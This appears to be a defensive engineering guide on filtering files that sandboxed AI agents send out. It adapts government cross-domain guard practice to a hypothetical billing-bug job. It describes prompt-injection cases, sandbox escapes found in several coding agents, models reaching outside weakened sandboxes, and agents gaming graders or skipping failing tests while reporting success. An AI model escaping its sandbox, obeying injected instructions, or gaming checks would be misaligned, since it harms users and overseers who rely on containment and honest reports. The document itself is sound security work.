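# Checking the files that a sandboxed AI agent sends out

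## What leaves a sandbox and what a cross-domain guard does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and calling other software, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Companies often confine an agent to a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts which files, tools and networks it can access (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Sandboxes differ between products. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a container on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session; a restricted process on a programmer's machine that can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default; and a full virtual machine (a simulated computer with its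 own operating system) that can access only the folders the user has opened to it.

All of these arrangements let some output leave the sandbox, since an agent whose work stayed inside would be of little use. An artifact is any file or text that an agent produces and that leaves its sandbox. Common artifacts include patches (sets of changes to source code), documents, spreadsheets, archives such as ZIP files, software packages for other programs to install, and text on a user's screen. Text counts because a person may follow a link in it or paste a command from it, and because another AI model may treat it as instructions. A consumer is any program, person or model that opens, runs or acts on an artifact after release.

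A sandbox limits what an agent can do while it works, but it does not control what a consumer later does with a file, and the consumer usually has wider permissions than the agent had. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research from July 2026 by the company Pillar Security in which a coding agent never left its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran. Agents can also escape a sandbox. OpenAI models did so during a benchmark and reached the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to InfoQ (2026). A stronger sandbox might have stopped OpenAI's models, but it would not have stopped the trusted program from running the file in Pillar's research. Preventing that requires an export gate, the set of checks every artifact must pass between the sandbox and its recipient. Each check is called a filter and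 may pass, change or reject the artifact.

### Two dangers and three sources

An artifact can harm whoever opens it. Many formats allow active content, which is any part that executes or fetches something, such as macros in a document, formulas and remote links in a spreadsheet, or an install script in a package. Most active content is harmless, and it is sometimes the file's main purpose. A payload is content that makes a consumer do something the consumer's owner did not intend.

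An artifact can also leak information that should have stayed inside, even if it has no active content. A customer's home address in a plain text file is a leak whatever program opens it. A test for one danger does little to detect the other, because stripping every macro from a workbook leaves the addresses in its cells, and a search for addresses won't catch a hostile macro.

An agent can produce a bad artifact because of prompt injection, in which an outsider puts instructions into something the agent reads and the model mistakes them for part of its task. Anthropic describes a case, disclosed by a third party, in Claude Cowork, its agent for desktop work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination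 address, which belonged to Anthropic's own service and which Cowork needs to function. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential.

Models resist most such instructions, but not reliably enough to make other checks unnecessary. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. An honest user can also pass on malicious instructions unknowingly. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a malicious prompt disguised as routine work, and Claude sent out the colleague's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic's explanation is that the model's defences depend on what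 the user wants, and here the user had typed the request.

An agent can also cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic rates the real-world impact of the cases described there as minimal. A similar mistake in a file might be a password left in a configuration script, or a real customer's record copied into a test to make the data realistic.

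An agent may also pursue an aim nobody gave it, often as a shortcut to its assigned task. The best evidence comes from Siren, an evaluation in which O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something helpful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models did. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so these results don't show how often this happens in everyday work, and escaping a sandbox is different from planting something in a spreadsheet. Still, Siren makes it hard to argue that a model with an ordinary task will stay within its bounds simply because nobody asked it to leave them.

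Someone inspecting the finished file usually cannot tell which source it came from. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), guidance on linking sensitive networks from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, says that the source of a threat is unlikely to matter, because a system protecting valuable information should withstand all possible attackers. This seems right about what the gate must withstand, but it is less helpful for judging whether a particular filter is good enough, because accidental leaks are not disguised. A search for strings shaped like card numbers will find those an agent copied by accident but may well miss those that somebody disguised. The directorate also warns that searching for forbidden words will not by itself stop a malicious export.

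### Guards and firewalls

Governments face a similar problem when a secret network has to exchange data with a less secret one. They call each side a security domain, meaning a network or system run under one security policy by one authority. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Pentagon briefing, uses the formal definition from the US Committee on National Security Systems, which adds that a domain operates "at a single security level". Adam's examples range from the Pentagon's classified networks down to the wiring that links the controllers in a vehicle, and the Australian Signals Directorate includes development and test networks with looser rules than the live system.

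A sandbox fits that last description fairly well, which makes the company network that receives its artifacts a second domain. The fit is loose in that both usually belong to the same company and neither has been given a classification.

A cross-domain guard is a system that inspects and filters data passing between two security domains. The wider official term is cross-domain solution, and the two are not quite the same. In the directorate's usage a guard is a proxy that filters data, typically on its way out of a network, and it may lack some of the protections that a full solution needs around it. Solutions come in different types:

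- A transfer solution moves files or messages between domains, in one direction or both.
- An access solution lets a person at one desk see and use systems in several domains without moving files between them. In Adam's account keystrokes and mouse movements go down to the less sensitive domain and a picture of the screen comes back up. More units of this type are in use than of any other.
- A multi-level solution keeps data of different sensitivity in one store, labels each item and gives each user only what that user may see. The directorate considers such systems very difficult to vouch for, and as of 2021 it knew of no authorised one in Australia.

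An export gate is a small transfer solution. An access solution can still be useful, because a recipient who only needs to read a report could view it on a screen inside the sandbox without receiving the file. A patch, though, has to reach the repository to be useful. The directorate lists changing working practices to reduce data transfers as a possible alternative to installing another cross-domain solution, but cautions that this may increase business risk.

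People new to guards often ask whether a guard is just a firewall, so Adam's briefing includes a slide comparing the two. The table combines his comparison with the directorate's comparison of cross-domain solutions and ordinary network gateways.

| | Cross-domain guard | Firewall or ordinary gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Connects | Domains at different levels of trust | Usually domains at the same level |
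| Starting point | Opens a path that is normally closed | Closes paths that are normally open |
| Examines | The content of files and messages | Mainly connections and packets |
| Moves data by | Ending the original connection and sending on filtered data | Often forwarding the original traffic |
| Permits | Few services | Many services |
| Testing | Special government-run testing and authorisation | Commercial testing can suffice |

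The row on what each one examines matters most for artifacts. When a spreadsheet leaves a sandbox for a file server, a firewall checks little more than whether the sandbox may talk to that server over that port. A guard has to open the spreadsheet. The filter in the Cowork case made a firewall's kind of decision, judging an upload by its destination. Anthropic's repair made the same kind of decision stricter by having the proxy check whose credential the request carries. That was the right repair for that theft, but it would not help with a file that has the wrong contents and travels to the right place under the right credential.

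The directorate says that the more complex the data, the harder it is to be confident in whatever inspects its content, so it treats a short list of allowed data types as an important part of the design. Fixed-format military messages are far easier for a guard to check than office documents, and agents mostly produce files that are hard to check.

### Why a sandbox needs import and export controls

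When two domains connect, the more trusted one is called the high side and the other the low side. Data entering the high side is an import, and data leaving it is an export. Guards treat the two differently because the high side's owners worry about different risks from each.

The concern with imports is malware. The directorate lists antivirus signatures and behavioural analysis among the controls, but it prefers, where possible, to convert the file into another format, which keeps the information but replaces the original bytes. For exports, where the concern is leaks, a guard checks whether a message's classification label permits the destination. Someone who knows the material may also have to approve the release, with technical help, since people are bad at spotting hidden content. The directorate wants a two-way system to have a physically separate path for each direction, with filters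 suited to that path's traffic.

Controls against malware can't replace controls against leaks, and conversion shows why. Conversion defends against malware by keeping a document's meaning and discarding its original form, so sensitive information in the text can still leak. If a report has a customer's address on page 3, the converted report will have it too. Conversion helps a little with exports because it can remove stray metadata and other hidden content, but a document isn't safe to release just because it has been through a malware filter.

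The two dangers also combine. One threat in the Australian guidance is an attacker on the low side who sends malicious software up to bring secrets back down. Prompt injection follows much the same route when the instructions come in with a web page and the secrets go out in an artifact.

A sandbox can be the low side and the high side at once. It is the low side as a source of code and documents, because its owner distrusts what comes out, and every artifact entering the company's systems is an import. But if the agent has been working with customer records or private source code, the sandbox is also the high side for those secrets, and every artifact is an export. Classified networks seldom have this problem, because the more secret network is normally the more trusted one too. The directorate does allow that trust and sensitivity may not match, and gives systems that protect critical infrastructure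 as its example. In a sandbox the mismatch is routine. A single file can be both an import and an export, so it needs both sets of controls, and passing one set should never exempt it from the other.

The export controls are the weaker set because there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data. The directorate concedes that a guard handling complex formats is unlikely to eliminate leaks entirely. The guard can still narrow the covert channels, which are ways of carrying information through a path not meant to carry it. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is therefore attractive. Anthropic points out that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leave it, regardless of who is to blame for an attempt to take them out. But some jobs cannot be done without the secrets.

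### An example: the billing job

Take an invented company that sells software subscriptions. Customers who change plans in the middle of a month are sometimes charged twice, and the company sets an agent to find the bug and fix it. The agent works in a sandbox with a copy of the private repository and access to customer data, since the fault shows up only in real billing histories. It returns four artifacts:

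- a patch that changes 14 files in the repository;
- a PDF report on the cause of the bug, for the managers and the company's outside accountants;
- a spreadsheet of 2,000 rows, one for each wrong charge, from which the finance team will issue refunds;
- a ZIP of test files, which the company's test server will unpack and run.

Everything in that list is ordinary, but any of it could go wrong. A customer might have written a support ticket containing instructions for an AI model, and the agent might have followed them and added a line to the patch that has nothing to do with billing. It might have filled the test files with real customer data because it needed plausible names. Or it might have changed the settings to skip the one test that still failed, then reported success.

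The spreadsheet is hard to handle even if the agent did everything right, because the finance team needs to know which customers to refund. A rule that no customer data may leave the sandbox would block the file the company asked for. The gate needs a narrower rule, perhaps that account numbers and refund amounts may go to finance but home addresses and card details may not. If somebody in finance later forwards the sheet to the accountants, they will receive a file that was checked only for release to finance.

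## Listing what may leave and which programs will act on it

Writing a good filter for the refund spreadsheet requires knowing which programs will open it. The finance clerk's spreadsheet program will, but a virus scanner may read the file first, the mail program may draw a preview before the clerk clicks on anything, and a search service may copy the text into its index. The same bytes can affect each program differently. Building an export gate therefore starts with an inventory that lists, for every type of artifact, the programs that will process it, what each one does automatically, and whose privileges it uses.

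Most automatic actions are one of five kinds: running, loading, scanning, rendering and indexing. A test server runs the files it receives. An editor loads settings files that change its behavior, and it scans a project to find out which tools the project uses. A mail program renders previews. A search service indexes text, which can be harmful if an AI model reads from the index. After the internal phishing exercise of February 2026, Anthropic staff posted the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The staff added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would show if anything picked up the message. An agent's memory files belong in the inventory for the same reason. The agent reloads them each time it starts, including any instructions an attacker has planted there.

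The privileges matter because they determine how much damage a mistake can do. A script can do little under a throwaway account on an empty machine, but under a developer's account it can read the developer's keys and cloud credentials. Most helper programs on a developer's machine run under that developer's account.

### Seven findings in four coding tools

Pillar Security's July 2026 research is the best public evidence of how easily the makers of agents overlook a program that will act on an agent's files. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report seven findings in four products: the AI code editor Cursor, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They found that in almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted component outside its sandbox would later run, load, scan or treat as safe.

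"Almost every case" is a slight overstatement. Going by the descriptions of the seven findings, a file in the project folder did the damage in four. The other three involved commands and services the agent could reach, and a check on outgoing files would probably have missed them. Pillar also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells a product that monitors handovers between agents and other programs. Still, public vulnerability records and the vendors' replies confirm most of the facts.

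Pillar sorts the findings into four classes of failure. The largest, with four findings, is project configuration that is really executable code:

- Cursor trusted a settings file in the project that defined hooks, which are commands a program runs automatically at a set moment. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.
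- A Python extension in Cursor trusted the copy of Python it found in the project, which the agent could replace. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), published three weeks after Pillar's report, gives 3.1.2 as the repaired version.
- Cursor's sandbox trusted file paths to tell it where the settings of Git, the version-control program, were kept, and Git allows them to be elsewhere. Pillar lists this as patched in 3.0.0.
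- Antigravity trusted a file of editor tasks that the agent had written, and the editor later ran the tasks. Google downgraded the report.

Another class is the denylist sandbox, which permits everything its developers didn't think to forbid. Antigravity's macOS sandbox worked this way and left access to operating-system features that could start programs outside the sandbox. Google downgraded the report of this flaw too.

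Codex approved certain Git commands as "safe" by name, although their arguments could make a command that looked read-only write files or start other programs. OpenAI paid a high-severity bounty for the finding and changed Codex to inspect the arguments as well. Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026) lists 0.95.0 as the repaired version. In September 2026, MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) recorded that Codex had again misjudged some commands as safe, this time because it parsed a piece of PowerShell syntax differently from PowerShell itself. This kind of parser disagreement, in which two programs interpret the same bytes differently, can also defeat a file filter. Cursor had already told the security company HiddenLayer that its own list of permitted commands was "best-effort, not a security boundary", according to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025).

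The last class is the privileged local daemon, a background program with wide permissions that will do work for whoever can contact it. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI all let their agents reach Docker Desktop, a program for running software in containers, and it could do things on the host that the sandboxes forbade. Pillar's summary table marks this finding as fixed, but that is true only of Cursor. As Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, tells it, three vendors' teams gave three different answers to nearly the same report:

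- Cursor rated the problem as high severity and repaired it, in version 3.0.0 according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026).
- OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but filed it as informational and declined to issue a public vulnerability number. It argued that Codex denies access to such local services unless the user explicitly allows it.
- The Gemini CLI team said that its documentation already described the risk.

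OpenAI's argument depends on how a team has set up Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* places the rule on local services in a network proxy that is off by default. Commands also have no network access by default, but a team that turns it on should turn on the proxy too.

### How far to rely on a vendor's severity rating

Google classified both Antigravity reports as "other valid security vulnerabilities" and lowered their severity because it judged them difficult to exploit. An attacker would need social engineering, or a user who trusts a repository containing hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google had patched neither vulnerability when the research came out.

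Ranking reports this way is defensible, because a flaw that depends on a user's misplaced trust endangers fewer people than one with no preconditions. The ranking is less useful to someone building an export gate, who has to assume that the agent has already gone wrong and work out what could happen next. In the billing job, the user already trusts the repository because it belongs to the company, and the hostile text could arrive in a customer's support ticket. A downgraded finding therefore belongs in the inventory as much as a high-scoring one does.

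### Project configuration as code

For decades developers have kept files in their projects that specify how to build, test and launch the software. People wrote those files, and colleagues usually reviewed them, so editors and other tools came to act on them automatically. An agent can now write the same files in seconds. That change led to all four of Pillar's file-based findings and several cases outside its research.

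Anthropic had the problem in Claude Code, its coding agent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports of Claude Code acting on the contents of a folder before the user had said whether to trust the folder. In the clearest case, a settings file in a downloaded repository defined a hook that ran at startup. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read project configuration only after the user accepts the trust prompt. The fix protects a developer who opens a stranger's repository, but it does much less against an agent that changes the configuration later, because the developer has already accepted the prompt by then.

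OpenAI has had to repair Codex for a similar reason. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw in how Codex handled configuration files that let an attacker run code once the user opened a malicious folder. In Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, the overlooked program was Codex itself. When it collected information about a repository, a setting stored there could make Git start a helper program outside the sandbox. An ordinary Git clone does not copy that setting, so the attack required the repository to arrive with its configuration intact. The inventory should therefore record how an artifact is sent as well as what it is, because a patch and a copy of the whole folder may deliver different things to the same editor.

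The working rule is to treat a configuration file as code until somebody has shown that no consumer executes anything because of it. Pillar Security's *The hook was already in the workspace* proposes much the same test, which is whether anything outside the sandbox will trust the file enough to execute it, regardless of whether the agent was allowed to write it. For leaks, the inventory should also record who else can read the file once a consumer has copied it somewhere.

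On a developer's machine, there is often no chance to check a file before it leaves the sandbox. The agent and the editor share one project folder, so a file leaves the sandbox as soon as the agent saves it, and a helper program may open it microseconds later. An export gate only works if finished files are held where the programs that use them cannot access them.

### Comparing the remedies

Cohen and colleagues recommend denying by default. A sandbox would then forbid every operation that is not on a list, and an export gate would release an artifact only if the inventory includes its type and the programs that will act on it. Lisichkin found that the stricter sandboxes of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI closed the route that had worked against Antigravity. They failed at Docker because their rules covered the agent's own process but not a service acting on its behalf. An inventory that lists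 file types but omits background programs would have the same gap.

A narrower measure is to make executable configuration files read-only for the agent, or to ask a person before the agent changes one. Codex keeps three configuration folders read-only inside an otherwise writable project. If Git's settings are stored elsewhere, Codex follows the pointer and protects them there. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* extends the protection to settings for development containers. The weakness is that somebody has to keep the list of protected names complete. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records that Cursor closed one route through writable Git settings in version 2.5, but Pillar later found another way past the path rules. Asking a person is not a sure remedy either, since Anthropic's users approved about 93% of the permission prompts they saw. Some jobs, such as repairing a broken build,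 require the agent to edit these files.

Running the helper programs under the agent's own restrictions avoids the problem of names. If the Python extension can do no more than the agent could, it matters much less which file the agent altered. But helpers often need wider access to do their work. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists hooks, language servers, local tool servers and the command that draws the status line among the programs that run outside Claude Code's sandbox with the user's full access. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic moved the local tool servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes had to talk to other programs on the host. Pillar recommends restricting helpers "where possible", a qualification that may exclude many of them.

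An easier variant is to switch off the helper's automatic behaviour. For the Python finding, Pillar Security's *The sandbox let me edit a venv and something else ran it* suggests either turning off the automatic search for interpreters or preventing the agent from changing the files concerned. Turning off the search seems better where developers will accept it, since it also protects them from hostile files from other sources.

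Marking the files that the agent wrote lets another control apply a stricter rule to them and helps investigators later, but it doesn't block anything by itself. Marking is easy at an export gate, because everything that arrives there came from the sandbox, but hard in a shared project folder, where the agent's files are mixed with files from people and downloaded repositories. Most programs that receive the files were built before agents existed and will ignore the mark, so the gate has to act on it before releasing the files.

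The choice of remedy depends largely on who controls the consumer. The billing company runs its own test server and can restrict it. The company doesn't control the PDF viewer on an outside accountant's laptop, so it can only change or withhold the file.

### The inventory for the billing job

Suppose the company's finance team imports the refund sheet into a payment program, and a search service with an AI assistant covers the shared drive that holds the reports. The inventory might then look like this.

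| Artifact | Consumer and its privileges | Automatic action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, source files | Test server, under its own account | Builds the program and runs the tests | Review |
| Patch, configuration files | Developers' editors and Git tools, under each developer's account | Load settings, run tasks and hooks | Refuse, unless the job called for the change; then review |
| PDF report | Viewers used by managers and accountants, under each reader's account | Render pages; may run scripts or fetch links | Change: remove active content |
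| PDF report | Search service and AI assistant, with access to the shared drive | Index the text and use it in answers | Review the text for instructions and customer details |
| Spreadsheet | Finance clerk's spreadsheet program, under the clerk's account | Calculates formulas; may fetch remote data | Change: keep plain values and approved columns |
| Spreadsheet | Payment program, with authority to issue refunds | Reads each row as an instruction to pay | Review totals and a sample of rows |
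| ZIP of test files | Test server, under its own account | Unpacks the archive and runs the contents | Review; run without production credentials |
| Agent's closing message | Developer's chat window, under the developer's account | Displays the text | Allow as plain text without live links |

Three of the artifacts have more than one consumer, and the decisions differ by consumer. The gate releases whole files, so a file has to satisfy every row that applies to it, unless the company makes a separate version for each recipient. For example, it could give the accountants a sheet of totals that lists no customers and give finance the full sheet.

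Of the programs that act on these files, a search for malware would be most likely to miss the payment program. It reads a sheet of plain numbers with no active content, yet one wrong figure sends money to the wrong customer. The closing message is easy to forget because nobody thinks of it as a file. It was not among the four artifacts the company asked for, but it also leaves the sandbox.

The gate's own filters ought to be on the list too. They open every artifact before anybody else does, often with generous permissions.

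### Signs that the list is incomplete

The list of programs that will act on a file goes out of date whenever one of those programs gains a feature. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a case from the summer of 2026. Cursor's command-line agent had a feature that creates a separate copy of a project for the agent to work in. While setting up the copy, Cursor ran a command from a configuration file in the repository before the user had said whether to trust the repository. The command ran outside the sandbox even when the user had switched the sandbox on. Cursor had fixed a similar fault in 2025, five months before it released this feature. Manifold Security reported the problem on 20 July, and within three days Cursor made the command wait until the user had trusted the repository. Cursor then closed the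 report as having no security impact and published no advisory. Manifold said in August that the command still ran outside the sandbox in current versions.

A team that waited for advisories would not have heard of this one, so the inventory's owner has to recheck each program that uses the files after every update to that program. The owner can do this by sending a harmless marked file through the gate and watching which programs open it, much as Anthropic's canary string was meant to show which agents had read the Slack thread.

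In daily operation, the clearest sign of a missing entry is an unlisted program opening a released file, or a listed one starting a new process soon after reading it. The agent's own logs won't show this. Codex can export records of prompts, approvals and tool results if someone turns the export on, but these cover what the agent did, not what an editor did with the file an hour later. Security software on the receiving machine is better placed to detect that. Anthropic's enterprise customers complained that such software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. This makes the agent harder to monitor, but the programs that open released files run outside that machine. To link an event to a particular file, the company needs to match it against the gate's record of what it released and when.

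How soon anyone notices a gap also depends on the gate's default. If the gate refuses unlisted types, a missing entry is noticed within days, because harmless files pile up in quarantine, the holding area for artifacts that failed a check, and the people waiting for them complain. The staff will be tempted to clear the pile with a general exception, but each type needs its own new row. If the gate lets unlisted types through, nobody complains, and the first sign of a gap may be a program doing something its owner never asked for.

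## Laying out the checks between sandbox and recipient

The inventory records what should happen to each type of artifact. Programs must open each file and apply the recorded decision, such as "keep plain values and approved columns", and they must run where the agent cannot alter them. A transfer guard sends every file along a fixed route through machines that the sender does not control.

### Why the checks run outside the sandbox

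Running the checks inside the sandbox would take fewer resources, since the files and computing power are already there. The drawback is that an agent often has administrator's rights there. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning dealt with this while training teams of agents in 147 practice environments. The agents share a command line with root access, the highest level of privilege on a Linux system. The sandbox withholds a few powers, such as setting the clock, but the agents can still rewrite almost any file, including the system libraries and the program that runs the platform's commands.

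Zarov and colleagues therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox. They keep the reference answers on an outside server, enforce network rules in an outside proxy, and have the server compare the sandbox's tools with a baseline from setup. They considered protecting the checking tools inside the sandbox with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. They rejected this as circular because the tool that computes the hashes would sit in the same sandbox. Uploading a clean checking tool would not help, since the agent controls the shell that runs it.

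Training rewards agents for high scores, so these agents had more reason to cheat than one repairing a billing bug. Even so, they probed the platform itself in only 25 of the environments, and Zarov and colleagues found no case in which an agent obtained credentials. Some of the team's checks still use tools inside the sandbox, and an agent could fool those checks by replacing several tools in a coordinated way, though the team has not seen one try. The case for moving the checks outside the sandbox therefore depends more on what an agent could do than on what agents have been caught doing. That is reason enough to move them for an export gate, where the change takes little work.

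Checking a file at an export gate is easier than the checking a grader does, because the gate needs only the file. It can read the sandbox's storage from outside, copy the bytes and examine them with its own tools. Any evidence produced inside the sandbox, such as a virus scan, a test report or a signature, is a claim by the agent and should not count towards release. Scans and tests are still worth running inside, because they catch honest mistakes before the file joins the queue.

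The gate should run outside the sandbox on its own machine, one that holds no secrets. Zarov and colleagues decided against building and grading submissions on their server because that would run the agents' code next to the reference answers. The gate's filters also need protection from the files they open, which the next section covers.

### A file's route through the guard

The guard first collects the billing job's refund spreadsheet by copying it to a place where the agent cannot write and recording its hash. Every later stage works from that copy, so the agent cannot get one version approved and substitute another. The guard also confirms which sandbox and job the file came from, and compares its size and type with set limits. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* calls the use of such limits flow control and adds that traffic at an unusual time should trigger an alert or a block.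 A sheet of 2,000 refunds should be well under a megabyte, so one of 300 megabytes should be questioned before any filter opens it.

The file then crosses a one-way link, which in a government guard is usually a hardware device called a data diode. The link stops anyone who has taken over a program on the receiving side from sending commands back through it, and it stops the sender from probing the guard and studying its replies. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes that separate paths for incoming and outgoing data make it much harder to launch an attack and extract information by the same route. But a diode gives no protection in the direction it permits, so one that points out of the sandbox will carry a stolen customer list as readily as a refund sheet.

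A diode also forces the guard to end the original network connection on the near side. Most file transfers use TCP, a protocol in which the receiver acknowledges what arrives, and no acknowledgement can come back through a diode. The guard therefore takes out the file and sends it across by a protocol that needs no reply, such as UDP. A program on the far side then opens a new connection to the next machine. This process, called a protocol break, protects the receiving network from malformed or hostile packets, because none of the original packets get that far, but it does not change the file's contents.

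Some designs place the filters in a separate zone between two diodes, which the directorate calls a diode sandwich. A hostile file that takes over a filter there cannot send data back to the sandbox. A company that rents its sandboxes from a cloud provider can rarely install a diode, so it has to use software instead. The gate can fetch finished files from the sandbox's storage, while a network rule enforced outside the sandbox blocks all direct connections between the sandbox and recipients. This is weaker than a diode because a configuration mistake can disable the rule.

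Next the guard splits the file into parts, because a filter that checks only the outer file may miss what is inside it. The ZIP of test files might hold a workbook, and the workbook an image. The directorate wants the guard to extract embedded files recursively and process each one separately. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the standard US catalogue of security controls, from the US standards institute NIST, adds that the organisation should prohibit more levels of embedding than its inspection tools can handle. The catalogue also requires that encrypted data not bypass the checks, and it treats data as encrypted if the filters do not recognise its encoding. A password-protected archive should therefore go no further unless the gate has the password.

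Each part then goes through the filters for its type. For the refund sheet, one filter might replace formulas with their values and another might remove the address column.

The next step is verification, which means checking a file against a strict, fully specified format without trying to recognise known attacks. It works best after the filters have turned a complicated file into a simple one, such as a plain table, because nobody can write a short, complete specification for everything a modern spreadsheet may contain. GCSB gives as examples checking that numeric fields hold only numbers, that other fields keep to a defined character set and that content stays within length limits. New Zealand's agencies must validate all data passing through a content filter on systems classified Confidential or higher, and should do so on all others. For the refund sheet, verification could require an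 account number of exactly eight digits, an amount below a set maximum and a reason code from a list of five. A home address in the account number field would then fail the check, whether the agent put it there by mistake or on purpose.

### Release, quarantine and what to tell the agent

Files that pass every check go to the recipient, and the rest go to quarantine. Australia's control ISM-1778, introduced in March 2022 for manual imports, requires all data that fails a security check to stay in quarantine until somebody has reviewed it and decided whether to release it. Some rejections will be wrong, so Zarov and colleagues recommend making blocks "re-evaluable".

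The guard should record both outcomes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says a transfer log should ideally show who authorised the transfer, what moved, where from and where to, when, why and how. NIST also calls for recording the filtering results for each message, so that staff can find out later why a filter changed or rejected it. At an export gate, the log should name the person or rule that approved the release as the authoriser, not the agent that asked for it.

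Deciding what to tell the agent about a rejection is harder. An honest agent can correct a spreadsheet quickly if it knows which column failed, but a detailed answer also shows a dishonest agent, or an outsider directing it, what the filters look for. Feedback can leak other information too. Zarov and colleagues found that 60 of their environments had returned some form of the reference answer to the model, mostly through feedback text, metadata or error messages. They cut the replies down to correctness, scores and counts. A gate could similarly return one of a few fixed codes, such as "wrong file type" or "needs review", and send the full explanation to a person. If the link out of the sandbox is strictly one-way, even the code needs a separate path back.

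### NIST's requirements for filters

NIST puts its rules on the movement of data under control AC-4, information flow enforcement, which has numbered enhancements in Revision 5 of the catalogue. Enhancements 3 to 32 mainly serve cross-domain systems, according to STIG Viewer's *Information Flow Enforcement*. Nine of them cover most of what an export gate's filters need to do, and the examples apply those nine to the billing job.

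| Enhancement | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Accept only fully enumerated formats, which restrict structure and content | Fixed columns, lengths and character sets for refunds |
| 15 | Examine data for unsanctioned information and stop it | Search for malicious code, card details and home addresses |
| 24 | Parse data into an internal normalised format and regenerate it | Read the cells into a plain table and write a new spreadsheet |
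| 25 | Sanitise data to reduce malicious content, hidden data and spills | Remove comments, hidden sheets and metadata |
| 27 | Use redundant, independent filters for each data type | Check the sheet with two unrelated spreadsheet readers |
| 28 | Arrange the filters in a linear pipeline | Give each filter only the output of the one before |
| 29 | Use an orchestration engine to confirm that filters finish without errors and in order | Have a controller check each filter's report |
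| 30 | Filter with multiple processes | Run each filter as a separate process |
| 31 | Prevent failed content from reaching the recipient's domain | Keep a rejected sheet out of finance's folder |

Enhancement 14 lists what may pass, while 15 lists what may not. When a file's format is as narrow as a refund row, listing what may pass is the stronger approach, as it was for sandboxes. Nobody can list all the acceptable contents of a report written in English or a patch of 14 files, so for those the gate has to rely more on review and on searching for prohibited content.

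NIST rates converting files to a normalised form among the most effective ways to stop malicious attacks and large classes of data theft. It gives no measurements, but the reasoning is good, since the new file contains only what the parser could interpret and the generator could write. How well this works for real office files depends on how the gate rebuilds them, which a later section covers.

The entry on sanitisation is less clear. Its requirement covers malicious content, hidden data and spills in a transfer, but its discussion defines sanitisation as irreversibly destroying data on a storage device or on paper. That definition suits disposing of an old disk, so the requirement is the part to follow for an export gate.

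### Why the filters stand in a line

NIST prefers to arrange redundant filters in a line because this ensures that they are "non-bypassable and always invoked". Each filter in a line needs the output of the one before it, so if one is skipped, the next has nothing to work on. If the filters instead work in parallel, each with its own copy of the file, another program has to send out the copies and collect the verdicts. If that program skips a filter, or treats a missing verdict as a pass, the file goes out without that filter's check and everything appears normal. A line also suits filters that change files, because parallel filters would produce different versions that somebody would have to merge.

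Files pass through the checks in order only if something enforces that order. NIST asks for discretionary access controls, which a file's owner can set, and mandatory ones, which the system imposes on everyone, including the owner. At the export gate, the account that runs the second filter should be able to read the first filter's output folder but no earlier folder. The program that sends files out should be able to read only the last folder.

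Running filters in parallel is faster, since three filters that take 5, 10 and 20 seconds need 35 seconds in sequence but only 20 in parallel. Few recipients of a refund sheet would notice the difference. NIST's objection is limited to parallel filtering of a single data type, so a gate may run one pipeline for spreadsheets and another for PDFs at the same time. The program that picks the pipeline then becomes critical, because a spreadsheet sent to the PDF filters may get no useful inspection.

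A line of filters does not protect against a filter that runs but does no work. Zarov and colleagues had a similar failure in their grading. They had asked agents to write a database server from scratch in Rust, and one agent's program merely started a server written in Python. A confined environment should have prevented this, but it had never engaged, and the grader silently fell back to running submissions with full access. Enhancement 29 addresses this kind of failure by requiring the orchestration engine to confirm that each filter completed without errors. NIST separates an error, such as a filter crashing on a spreadsheet, from a rejection, where the filter has done its job. After a crash, the gate has no information about the file.

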